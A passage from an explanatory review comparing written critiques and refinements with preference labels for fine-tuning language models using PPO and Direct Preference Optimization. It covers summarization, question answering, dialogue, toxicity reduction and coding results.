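| Dialogue, PPO | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.94 |
| Dialogue, Direct Preference Optimization | 3.54 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 3.99 |
| Questions, PPO | 3.64 | 3.70 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Questions, Direct Preference Optimization | 3.83 | 3.95 | 3.70 | 4.17 |

Preference labels may have done so well because a short summary has to balance completeness against brevity, and a comparison shows how a person weighed the two. Most critiques in the 2023 experiment instead asked for missing information. Combining the two kinds of feedback gave the best summaries in both trials.

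In question answering, preferences gave the best results with PPO, but refinements and critiques both beat them with Direct Preference Optimization. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the refinements, and it had probably learned facts that Vicuna had not. In dialogue, the kinds of feedback gave similar results when used alone, and mixing them was clearly better only with Direct Preference Optimization.

The evidence on harmful text is weaker. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used ALT to make GPT-2 less toxic, and its worst toxicity score over 25 continuations of a prompt fell on average from 0.527 to 0.082, compared with 0.218 for PPO. But PPO's scores came from an earlier version of the scoring service. When the team rescored Quark's old model with the current version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without any further training, so part of ALT's lead over PPO probably comes from the change of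 version. The same service chose ALT's feedback words, so the feedback included no comments written by people.

The ALT dialogue experiment is closer to a real comparison of the two kinds of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo described each reply with a set phrase such as "Harmless and very helpful", and ALT used those phrases to train the model. After 20 rounds, the model gave fewer harmful replies than one trained with Direct Preference Optimization, but it was not more helpful.

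Critiques should have the greatest advantage over labels in programming and mathematics, because a comment can identify the faulty line or step. Few experiments compare the two in these fields. Models trained with Text2Grad produced more working programs than models trained with Direct Preference Optimization, but Text2Grad had the help of critiques from GPT-4o. The 2023 programming experiment with human critiques did not include a model trained on labels. The revisions by Jin and colleagues improved ChatGPT's answers to common-sense and knowledge questions, but not to coding or mathematics questions. Their 1,000 records contained no coding or mathematics problems, and the test had only ten questions in each category, so the lack of improvement may be due more to the training data than to the form of the feedback.
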